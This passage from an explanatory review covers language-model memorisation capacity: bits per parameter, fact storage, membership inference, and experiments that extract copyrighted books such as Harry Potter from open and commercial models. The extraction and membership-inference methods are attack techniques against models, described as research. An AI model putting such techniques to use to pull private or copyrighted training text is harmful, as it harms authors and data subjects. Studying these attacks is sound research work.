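Measured capacity rises quickly with training time at first. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time raised the measurement by only 2 to 4%, so the remaining gain from training longer alone is probably modest.

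Large datasets take the longest to memorise. For one of their networks, Morris and colleagues tracked the number of memorised bits throughout training on datasets of different sizes. Except for the two largest, all datasets of 16,000 or more sequences ended within about 3% of one another. The two largest, with 4 and 8 million sequences, had reached only about 80% and 55% of that level when training stopped, because with a fixed number of steps the network sees each sequence in a larger set less often. A reader could mistake this dip for a loss of capacity. Taking the maximum over dataset sizes avoids the mistake, provided that at least one dataset is large enough to fill the network and small enough to learn in the time available.

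Storage also becomes harder as a network fills up. Close to capacity, the error in Liu's linear layers abruptly becomes much more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so training needs smaller steps. Song and Ye measured how training time increases. According to the curve they fitted, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to learn random labels that take up a tenth of its estimated capacity, and about 3,100 for labels that take up half.

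Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found capacity growing only in proportion to the parameters because the researchers tuned and trained their models too little. Their own logarithmic law for the necessary width comes from experiments on one-layer transformers. They trained these models for up to 40,000 passes through sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts and ran 60 tuning trials for each of two learning-rate schedules.

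This is less of a conflict than it appears. Width isn't the number of parameters, and Basareh and colleagues leave the large embedding table, which holds a trained vector for every name in the vocabulary, out of their main parameter count. The vocabulary grows with the number of facts. If it grows in proportion, N facts need a table of about N × log N numbers, and since each fact carries about log N bits, the stored bits per parameter stay roughly constant. Undertraining doesn't explain the result of Morris and colleagues either, because near capacity their network with 3.7 million parameters was trained on about 18,000 sequences, more than 100,000 times each.

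### From random tokens to useful knowledge

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with an 816-billion-parameter model, which is about 40,000 times as large as the biggest one that Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on text, in separate experiments. Capacity has grown in proportion to the number of parameters over more than two orders of magnitude in transformers and over several in recurrent networks, and none of the measurements suggests that this changes at larger sizes. But filling a very large model with noise would be expensive and of no practical use, so it is unlikely that anyone will check this directly.

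A more serious limitation is that the random-token figure estimates the total space without measuring how many useful facts would fit into it. A random sequence counts as stored if the model can predict it from its exact beginning. For a fact to be useful, the model must be able to produce it in answer to a question it has never seen in that wording. This requirement is harder to meet, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented facts gave a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter. Real text also has structure that random tokens lack, so a model that already knows the language needs fewer bits to store a sentence, but it must use some of its weights to know the language.

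Finally, the method repeats every sequence as many times as needed, whereas a deployed model would usually see a user's message only once. The method therefore doesn't measure how much a model can store in its weights from a single reading, and that amount can change with experience. After Nguyen and colleagues switched to new sequences, their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of them after a single presentation.

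## Measuring capacity with invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a language model can store in a form that lets it answer questions about them. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, then used the models' remaining errors to calculate how many bits of fact the weights must contain. When the facts were repeated enough in training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter.

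### The bits in a biography

Allen-Zhu and Li treat knowledge as tuples of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birth date, 2 October 1996). They pick each value at random from a fixed list, so a model can reliably output it only by storing it. They then use sentence templates to turn the tuples into English, as in "She completed her education with a focus on Communications."

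Each person has six attributes, and the text also reveals a pronoun. The information in each item is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values.

| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Working city | set by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
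| Total | | 47.59 |

The working city adds nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

The model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names are in the set. For a set of 100,000 people, this takes about log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000) = 10.6 bits per name. That brings the total to 58.2 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits for the whole set.

### From errors to bits learned

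A model can know part of a fact. If it gives the right university a probability of 1/4, it has 2 bits of loss left out of the original 8.23, so it has learned 6.23. For a set of N people, the total is

bits learned = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (47.6 − value loss)

where N₀ is the 160 million possible names and the losses are averages per person, in bits. Only the names and values count. A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" tells the reader nothing about the person, so its loss stays out of the sum.

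The name loss can't fall to zero, because a model that has to produce the name of someone in the training set has N equally good choices and can do no better than giving each a probability of 1/N. For 100,000 people, this leaves a loss of 16.6 bits out of 27.3, and the difference is the 10.6 bits above.

Suppose a model with 2.5 million parameters has learned these names perfectly and still has an average loss of 7.6 bits on each person's values. It has learned 10.6 + 40 = 50.6 bits per person, or about 5.1 million in total, which is 2 bits per parameter.

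Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small correction terms, the weights need at least as many bits as the dataset carries minus the remaining loss. This is similar to the counting bound for partly remembered data.

For these biographies, the count excludes the information the model must store about the lists of possible values, such as the names of the 300 universities. Allen-Zhu and Li add a term for this information when they count a second family of datasets, where the values are random strings.

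### Two bits after a thousand exposures

Each time a biography came up in training, the computer chose new sentence templates and a new order for them. Each person had about 11 trillion possible biographies, so a model could train on the same facts 1,000 times and almost never receive the same text twice. Allen-Zhu and Li call each of these repetitions an exposure. One pass through a large web collection may give a model a million exposures to a famous fact.

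The models used a slightly modernised GPT-2 design, had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and were trained on invented facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When a dataset held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

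The 2-bit figure also held when random strings replaced the real-looking values, with between 1 and 50 attributes per person and between 10 and 10,000 possible strings per list. Changing the network's design made little difference after 1,000 exposures. The LLaMA and Mistral designs, which many open models use, came close to 2 bits. So did a transformer without feed-forward layers, which shows that attention layers can store facts too.

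Differences between designs appeared at 100 exposures. GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to a type of feed-forward layer in LLaMA and Mistral that trains less stably. Removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. In a later paper in the series, Allen-Zhu used the same test at 100 exposures to compare transformers with linear models, which replace attention with a running state of fixed size. When both had small extra layers that mix neighbouring tokens, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge but were much worse at multi-step reasoning.

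To check that the models could use what they had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of what they had memorised. Accuracy fell clearly, by a factor of 1.2, only in models right at the limit of their capacity.

This depended on the varied wording. In another version of the dataset, each person had one fixed biography, which the model read 1,000 times. The weights still held almost 2 bits per parameter. However, earlier experiments by the same two researchers had shown that a model trained on such text can recite the facts but answer almost no questions about them, so a bit count alone doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has stored.

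### Rounding the weights and adding experts

Rounding trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity at 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the 8 bits each weight could hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. The 4-bit models therefore stored less knowledge for their file size, at 0.18 bits per bit of file compared with 0.25 at 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that training with the rounding in place might do better.

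They also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and the network sends each token to only one or a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. With 32 experts per layer, a token passed through just 8.8% of the parameters, but capacity per parameter, counting every expert, was only 1.3 times lower than in an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100. A mixture-of-experts model can thus store facts in nearly all of its weights, and the total number of parameters is the right basis for estimating its capacity.

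### Facts in a stream of junk

Much web text is not worth storing. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li made useful biographies one-eighth of the training text and filled the rest with junk biographies from a pool of 100 million other invented people. The pool was so large that each person in it appeared less than once on average. The useful people still had 100 exposures each, but the model stored one-twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk, or roughly 0.05 bits per parameter.

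More repetition made up for much of the loss. After 1,000 exposures amid junk, capacity was about 0.8 bits per parameter, a factor of 1.3 below what 100 exposures gave without junk. With clean data, 1,000 exposures gave 2 bits per parameter. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

A source label helped even more. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". They did not tell the model what the token meant. With the label, 100 exposures gave half the capacity that they gave without junk data, instead of a twentieth, and 300 exposures gave the same capacity as 100 without junk.

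The labelled and unlabelled runs had the same amount of junk, so the weights must have had room for at least ten times as many useful facts as the unlabelled run stored. Running out of capacity therefore didn't cause the loss. A likely cause is interference, in which updates for each new person in the junk data disturbed what the network had begun to store about people in the useful data, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

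Labels also speed up training on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding web addresses to documents made training more data-efficient, and that the domain name alone was enough. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed labels of topic or quality did as well after 60 billion tokens as models trained without labels did after 100 billion. These studies measured performance on general tests, so they don't show how much of the gain came from storing more facts.

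In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with real web text and found a sharper effect. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 20% of the text, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. It began to improve steadily only when that share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, recalled almost nothing at a 30% share but got 80% right at a 40% share.

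Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its average loss the most per bit. Web text contains a practically endless supply of regularities worth learning, so storing a fact that appears below a certain frequency is never the best use of the next bit. If the people carried about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, storing all 320,000 would have taken only about a tenth of the smaller model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. A model can therefore fail to store a fact even when it has easily enough capacity to hold it.

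### Could 7 billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The version of their paper published at ICLR in 2025 still includes this inference, but no longer in the abstract.

The figure of 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model extrapolates from models with at most 500 million parameters, which is reasonable given how steady the ratio was. The estimate of how much knowledge Wikipedia and English textbooks contain is weaker. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate from publishers' catalogues that the content of all English textbooks would fit into 100,000 books of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words in total. They believe these 20.5 billion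 words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they give no calculation.

Their belief implies that the text holds less than 0.7 bits per word. Yet their sample biography holds 47.6 bits in 54 words, or nearly 0.9 bits per word. At that density, the 20.5 billion words would hold 18 billion bits. Real books repeat one another and spend many words on explanation, so the true density could be much lower, but nobody has measured it. The model would also need to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 times, it would store only 7 billion bits, and it would store less if the training text contained a lot of junk.

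An experiment with real facts gave a much lower estimate of capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li's. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to half a billion parameters on a table of real companies, listing facts such as the founding date or legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% of its answers exactly right. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew in proportion to model size.

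More passes helped up to about 1,000, in line with the number of exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li needed. With fewer than 35, the models learned almost no facts accurately. Lu and colleagues then gave one model 10% more facts than its estimated limit, and it failed to learn them all even after 3,000 passes. The model seems to have run out of capacity, though better tuning might have raised the limit.

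They repeated the experiment with Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and again found that capacity grew in proportion to model size. They extrapolated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, not counting its embedding table, to learn all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 passes. That is about 140 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Longer training would lower the figure, since 100 passes are far too few to reach full capacity. Still, even at only one bit each, 15 billion independent facts would exceed the smaller model's estimated capacity of 14 billion bits.

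Networks can also store the same information more than once. Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative. Although the second kind of fact follows from the first, learning both took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of facts that a model could have calculated from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. The models saved space only when the related facts had the same form, such as a company's type and its type code.

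*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a similar problem when the same facts appear in two formats. A model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people as short biographies and as questions and answers. It reached almost 100% accuracy on the questions but did worse on the biographies, which the paper attributes to competition for capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, however, the facts would fill the model only if they took up more than 4,600 bits per person, so the cause may be how the model was trained rather than a lack of room.

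Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a network needs no extra capacity to store the same facts in different words. They used LLaMA2, an earlier Meta model, to write 40 versions of each of up to a million biographies, and capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. Together, these results suggest that new wording takes up almost no capacity, while reversing a fact or deriving a new one from it can take as much as a separate fact. The number of bits a network needs to store an encyclopedia may therefore be well above the encyclopedia's information content.

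### A logarithmic law and the embedding table

Basareh and colleagues challenged the finding that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, arguing that it resulted from too little tuning and training in earlier experiments.

Their facts were triples of a subject, a relation and an object, like (Paris, capital of, France). They made 11 datasets, each with three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities. For each combination of subject and relation, they picked the object at random from all the entities, which gave between 45 and 49,920 facts per dataset. For each dataset, they then searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that got every fact right. A transformer's width is the length of the vector that represents each token.

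Each model trained on each fact up to 40,000 times, 40 times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment. In each trial, the search started at a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then narrowed the range to find the smallest width that worked, using three random starting points. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay and other settings.

The number of facts rose about 1,100-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest, while the necessary width rose only from 3.3 to 19. The best fit was

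width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a power law, but only because of the largest datasets, since both formulas fitted those with up to 6,240 facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew roughly as the 0.75 power of N. The number of weights outside the embedding table then grew faster than the number of facts.

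Since these other weights grow with the square of the width, the formula implies they need to grow only as (log N)². That would be slower than even the √N parameters that Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem requires. But every entity in these experiments is a separate token with its own vector in the embedding table, so the table grows with the dataset. Basareh and colleagues give the full count in their analysis. Here are some of their measurements.

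| Facts | Width needed | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 360 | 6.7 | 56% | 3.9 | 1.71 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 95% | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The largest dataset contains 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. The network has only 4,617 weights outside its embedding table. To store all of this, each would have to hold 152 bits, which is impossible for a 16-bit or 32-bit weight, so the embedding table, with about 316,000 numbers, must hold most of the information. Dividing the 700,000 bits by all the parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter, and this figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six datasets with 1,560 facts or more. A statistical test rejected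 the two formulas in which the figure keeps rising and accepted the two in which it levels off.

A constant number of bits per parameter also explains why the width grows logarithmically with the number of entities. Each of the 16,640 entities has three facts of 14 bits, so its vector has to account for about 42 bits. At 2.2 bits per number, that takes 19 numbers, which matches the measured width. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of vectors in the table, but picking one entity takes only one more bit, so each vector has to account for just three more bits and the width barely grows. The same calculation gives a width of 16.4 for the dataset with 12,480 facts, where the measured width was 16.0.

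Another of their experiments kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary 48-fold by using fewer entities and more relations. Without the large table, the network needed more weights elsewhere, and the width it needed rose from 6 to about 45. Their figures work out at 2.2 bits per parameter with the largest vocabulary and 1.8 with the smallest, where the table held only about a quarter of the parameters. So the rest of the network can store facts almost as densely as the table. Varying the depth from 1 to 16 layers at a width of 8 gives a similar result, between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter.

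One result from Basareh and colleagues suggests that some designs can store more per parameter. A network based on OLMo-3, a more recent open model, learned 6,240 facts with a width of only 6, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the network uses one embedding table for both input and output, as their GPT-2 networks do, or 2.7 if it uses separate tables. They don't give a total parameter count for this network, and they tested it on no more than 6,240 facts.

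Their experiments show that careful tuning and long training greatly reduce the size of the smallest network that can learn a dataset perfectly. They also show that capacity isn't proportional to the number of weights outside the embedding table when the vocabulary grows. But an ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells new names with existing tokens, so it gains no new embedding vectors as it learns about more people. For such a model, the logarithmic law doesn't remove the limit of a few bits per parameter.

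### Why facts give 2 bits and random sequences 3.6

The 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits are measures of different things. Morris and colleagues counted the information in every token of random sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and values in biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of fact recall in released models, nevertheless describes the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one. Morris and colleagues write that the lower figure came from rounding weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss of unrounded models and used rounding only as a later check.

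Precision can't account for the difference, because both groups trained mainly with 16-bit arithmetic. Training length is also an unlikely explanation. Morris and colleagues repeated their sequences far more than 1,000 times, but longer training doesn't seem to lift the figure for facts much above 2 bits. Lu and colleagues saw capacity level off at about 1,000 passes, and Basareh and colleagues' GPT-2 networks stayed below 2.2 bits on all 11 datasets after up to 40,000 passes.

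Part of the gap may come from information that the models store but the count leaves out. In the dataset with one fixed biography per person, the computer had chosen one of 50 templates for each of the six sentences and one of 720 orders for the sentences. These choices add 43 bits of random detail per person, almost as much as the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li note that models waste capacity on this detail, yet capacity for the facts fell only slightly. If the models had stored all the detail, their total would have been about 3.5 bits per parameter, close to the figure for random sequences. This idea is conjecture, because Allen-Zhu and Li don't report how much of the detail the models stored. It also wouldn't explain the result for varied biographies, where the wording changes each time and there is no fixed detail to store.

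Retrieval may also use up capacity. A model that recognises a random sequence once can then recall hundreds of bits, whereas connecting a name with an attribute yields perhaps 8 or 16, and the weights that make the connection take up capacity without adding to the count of stored bits. If so, longer values should give a higher figure, but Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter even for values made up of as many as 50 random parts.

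A network can also store more than 2 bits per parameter when the task is looking up short answers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer that learned to map random pairs of numbers to a third number. It stored 2.9 bits per parameter, although each answer was only 9 bits. Song and Ye measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. Network design and training settings can evidently matter as much as the kind of data.

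A direct test would train the same networks equally long on random sequences and on facts, and measure everything they store in each case. The better-supported estimate for facts that a model must recall to answer questions is 2 bits per parameter, or about 1 bit if each fact appeared only 100 times in training.

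## How much of their training text models memorise

The formula for memorised bits requires the source distribution Q, which no one knows for real text. Morris and colleagues approximated Q with the predictions of a second, stronger model.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

The researchers trained models of several sizes on samples of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. Cutting the pages this short turned another 1 to 2% of sequences into duplicates, so they removed those as well. The stronger model, called the "oracle", was the one that compressed the text best. It could have many more parameters than the model under test, and it was trained on a much larger collection that included the tested model's sample.

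Suppose the oracle needs 200 bits to encode a sequence and the small model needs 150. Better knowledge of the language can't explain the small model's advantage, so the 50-bit difference counts as memorised. If the small model needs 230 bits, none of the sequence counts as memorised.

Using the oracle as the reference makes the count too low in two ways. The oracle was trained on the same sequences and may have memorised parts of them, which makes them look more predictable than they are. A small model may also have stored part of a sequence and still need more bits than the oracle to encode the whole sequence, because it is worse at predicting the language in general.

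### When the text exceeds capacity

As the dataset grows, the total number of memorised bits rises and then stays flat for random tokens, but rises and then falls for FineWeb text. A small model trained on a little text learns that text better than the oracle does. With more text, the model can store less about each sequence and learns more of what the sequences have in common, so it does worse than the oracle on more and more sequences.

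The loss on text outside the training set changes at about the same point. It rises as the training data approach the model's capacity, then falls quickly once the data contain more bits than the model can store. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because test error can fall, rise to a peak and fall again as a model or its dataset grows. In these experiments, the improvement began at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model. That number is plausible because one of the networks had a capacity of 25 million bits, which 100,000 sequences would fill if each contained 250 bits, or about 4 bits per token.

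Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can reduce its training loss by storing individual examples. Once that capacity is full, the model has to use the same weights for many examples, and the patterns those examples share also help it predict new text. A spelling rule that saves one bit in each of a million sequences reduces the total training loss far more than storing any single sequence in full.

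The weights don't necessarily hold less information when the number of memorised bits falls, because that count leaves out general regularities and any fragments of sequences that the oracle still predicts better than the model does.

The sequences that a model memorises tend to be unusual. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could hold and found that it had memorised most about the sequences with the rarest words. Nearly all of the twenty most memorised sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. The training text had so few other examples in Japanese that the model had little chance to learn patterns that would have let it encode the sequence in fewer bits.

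### Generalising with room to spare

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right long before it does well on new ones. Morris and colleagues also write that grokking begins when a network's capacity fills up. Song and Ye tested this claim on small transformers and found that a network can generalise well before it is full.

Their networks learned division modulo a prime number. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The networks trained on half of all possible problems and were tested on the other half. For the prime 113, the training half has 6,328 problems. If the answers were random, they would carry about 43,000 bits, and storing them would take about 55,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye had measured. In some networks larger than the size needed to store every answer, test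 accuracy rose together with training accuracy. Test accuracy consistently lagged behind only in even larger networks.

Song and Ye attribute this to speed. For each network, they timed how long it took to fit random labels carrying the same amount of information, and how long it took to get 99% of the unseen division problems right. Both times shrink as networks grow, but memorising speeds up more. Small networks therefore find the rule before they can memorise the answers, while larger ones memorise the answers first. Ranking ten primes by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), though grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. This error varies with the task and the training settings.

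These results show that a model can generalise on arithmetic without first filling its capacity. They may not extend to web text, because a single short rule covers arithmetic completely. Full capacity could still push a model towards shared patterns, but Morris and colleagues offer this pressure only as one theory of double descent.

### Telling which texts a model has seen

Membership inference means determining from a model whether a particular text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues used the simplest method, which classifies a text as training data whenever the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the fraction of texts classified as training data that really were with the fraction of training texts the method finds. In their experiments, an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. The method can detect training texts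 that the model can't reproduce. In one case it scored 0.97 although the model couldn't complete any of the training sequences.

They then fitted a law in which the score depends on the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The score is close to 1 when the dataset is small for the model, and falls along an S-shaped curve towards 0.5 as the dataset grows. To test the law, they used it to choose dataset sizes for two much larger models, with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and then trained them on datasets of those sizes.

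| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The law fits well at both ends of the curve and worst in the middle, where the curve is steepest. At 64 tokens per sequence, the largest datasets have only about 7 tokens per parameter, and the score is already close to what guessing would give. Developers now train on 100 tokens per parameter or more, so the law predicts that this method will fail on the average text in a modern model's training data.

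Stronger methods do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to judge how surprising each text should be. They could detect whether a text was in the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance.

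A test can fail even when the model has stored something. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of seeing a document once. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and inserted documents of their own. They chose these at random, one from each of a set of pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The developer's original run, which used the same text in the same order without the insertions, served as the control.

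Across 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, one exposure to the inserted document shortened its codelength by 0.032 bits per token more than its partner's, or about 160 bits for a document of 5,000 tokens. On single documents, even with the near-identical original run for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents that weren't inserted found only 3.8% of those that were. But thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

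The same experiment separates storage from generalisation without an oracle. Most of the inserted text came from research papers. The model improved by 0.061 bits per token on papers it had never seen, and by a further 0.033 bits on papers it had seen once. So nearly two-thirds of its improvement on an inserted paper came from what it had learned about research papers in general.

### The average share of a token

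Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure from their experiments with random tokens, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Spread evenly over the training text, that leaves

28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token

or one bit for every 500 tokens or so. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, it would be about half as much.

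Suppose a good model needs 2.5 bits to encode an average token that it hasn't memorised. The 15 trillion tokens then carry 37.5 trillion bits, about 1,300 times what the weights can hold. Ordinary pretraining therefore already exposes a model to far more information than it can store, as learning in deployment might. Models still become useful because they keep only a tiny part of their training text.

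Models don't retain the same amount from every part of their training text. OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model, can hold about 3.6 billion bits and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so it can hold an average of about 0.0009 bits per token. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted near the end of training left about 35 times as much per token after one exposure. Most earlier text must therefore have left much less by the end of training than these documents did at first, and their traces also faded as training continued.

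A model can memorise almost nothing of its average training text and still store several books in full. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the first Harry Potter novel at about 77,000 words, or a little over 100,000 tokens. If the model's capacity were divided evenly over its training text, a book this long would get 192 bits, enough for 24 letters of plain text. Storing the whole book word for word would take about 250,000 bits, at 2.5 bits per token. That is 1,300 times the book's even share, but less than a thousandth of one per cent of the model's capacity.

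### Whole books in the weights

Some models have memorised whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

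The threshold of one in a thousand is a high probability for a 50-token passage. It means that the model can encode the passage in about 10 bits, whereas an unmemorised passage of that length would take about 125, at 2.5 bits per token. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

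The results varied greatly between books and models. The table gives the percentage of each book that lies within passages at or above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a less famous novel whose author had sued Meta.

| Model | Harry Potter, at 1% | Harry Potter, at 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
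| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had also memorised almost all of *1984*. It generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given the first few words. But for most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable even at the 0.1% threshold.

All three models in the table had trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from it. If the books average 100,000 tokens, 0.6% of the collection is 120 million tokens, or 300 million bits. Extractable book text would then take up only about a tenth of one per cent of the model's estimated capacity, even though the model is known for memorising books.

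Extraction tests underestimate how much a model has stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable from a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when copies with small differences counted too. A model may also hold a lot of information about a passage without reproducing it.

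Morris and colleagues argue that extraction can also overcount memorisation, because a model can produce a text by generalising well, and a suitable prompt can make it output almost anything. In their FineWeb experiments, the models trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences hardly more often than unseen ones, so generalisation explained nearly all the apparent extraction.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced unseen Wikipedia text about 24% as often as text from its training set, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Longer passages give much stronger evidence. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave comparable unseen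 text such low probabilities that anything above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, counted as memorised (a codelength of about 70 to 90 bits). No one could sample a passage near that threshold from the model in practice, but the model has still stored information about it.

These objections apply much more to FineWeb snippets that occur once in the data than to Harry Potter. General knowledge of English can't explain how a model reproduces a whole novel from a few words.

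Commercial models can also memorise whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words. In the best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 result is weak evidence of how much that model had memorised, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. They mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, but most runs still recovered 10% or less.

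*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce as much as 85 to 90% of some books. Cooper disputes this figure because it counts matches of as few as five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The models did produce some passages of hundreds of words, which is good evidence of memorisation, but the percentage isn't a reliable estimate of how much of a book the weights contain.

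### Repetition and model size

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data and when the prompt is longer. Later work has confirmed all three patterns and measured the effect of repetition more precisely.

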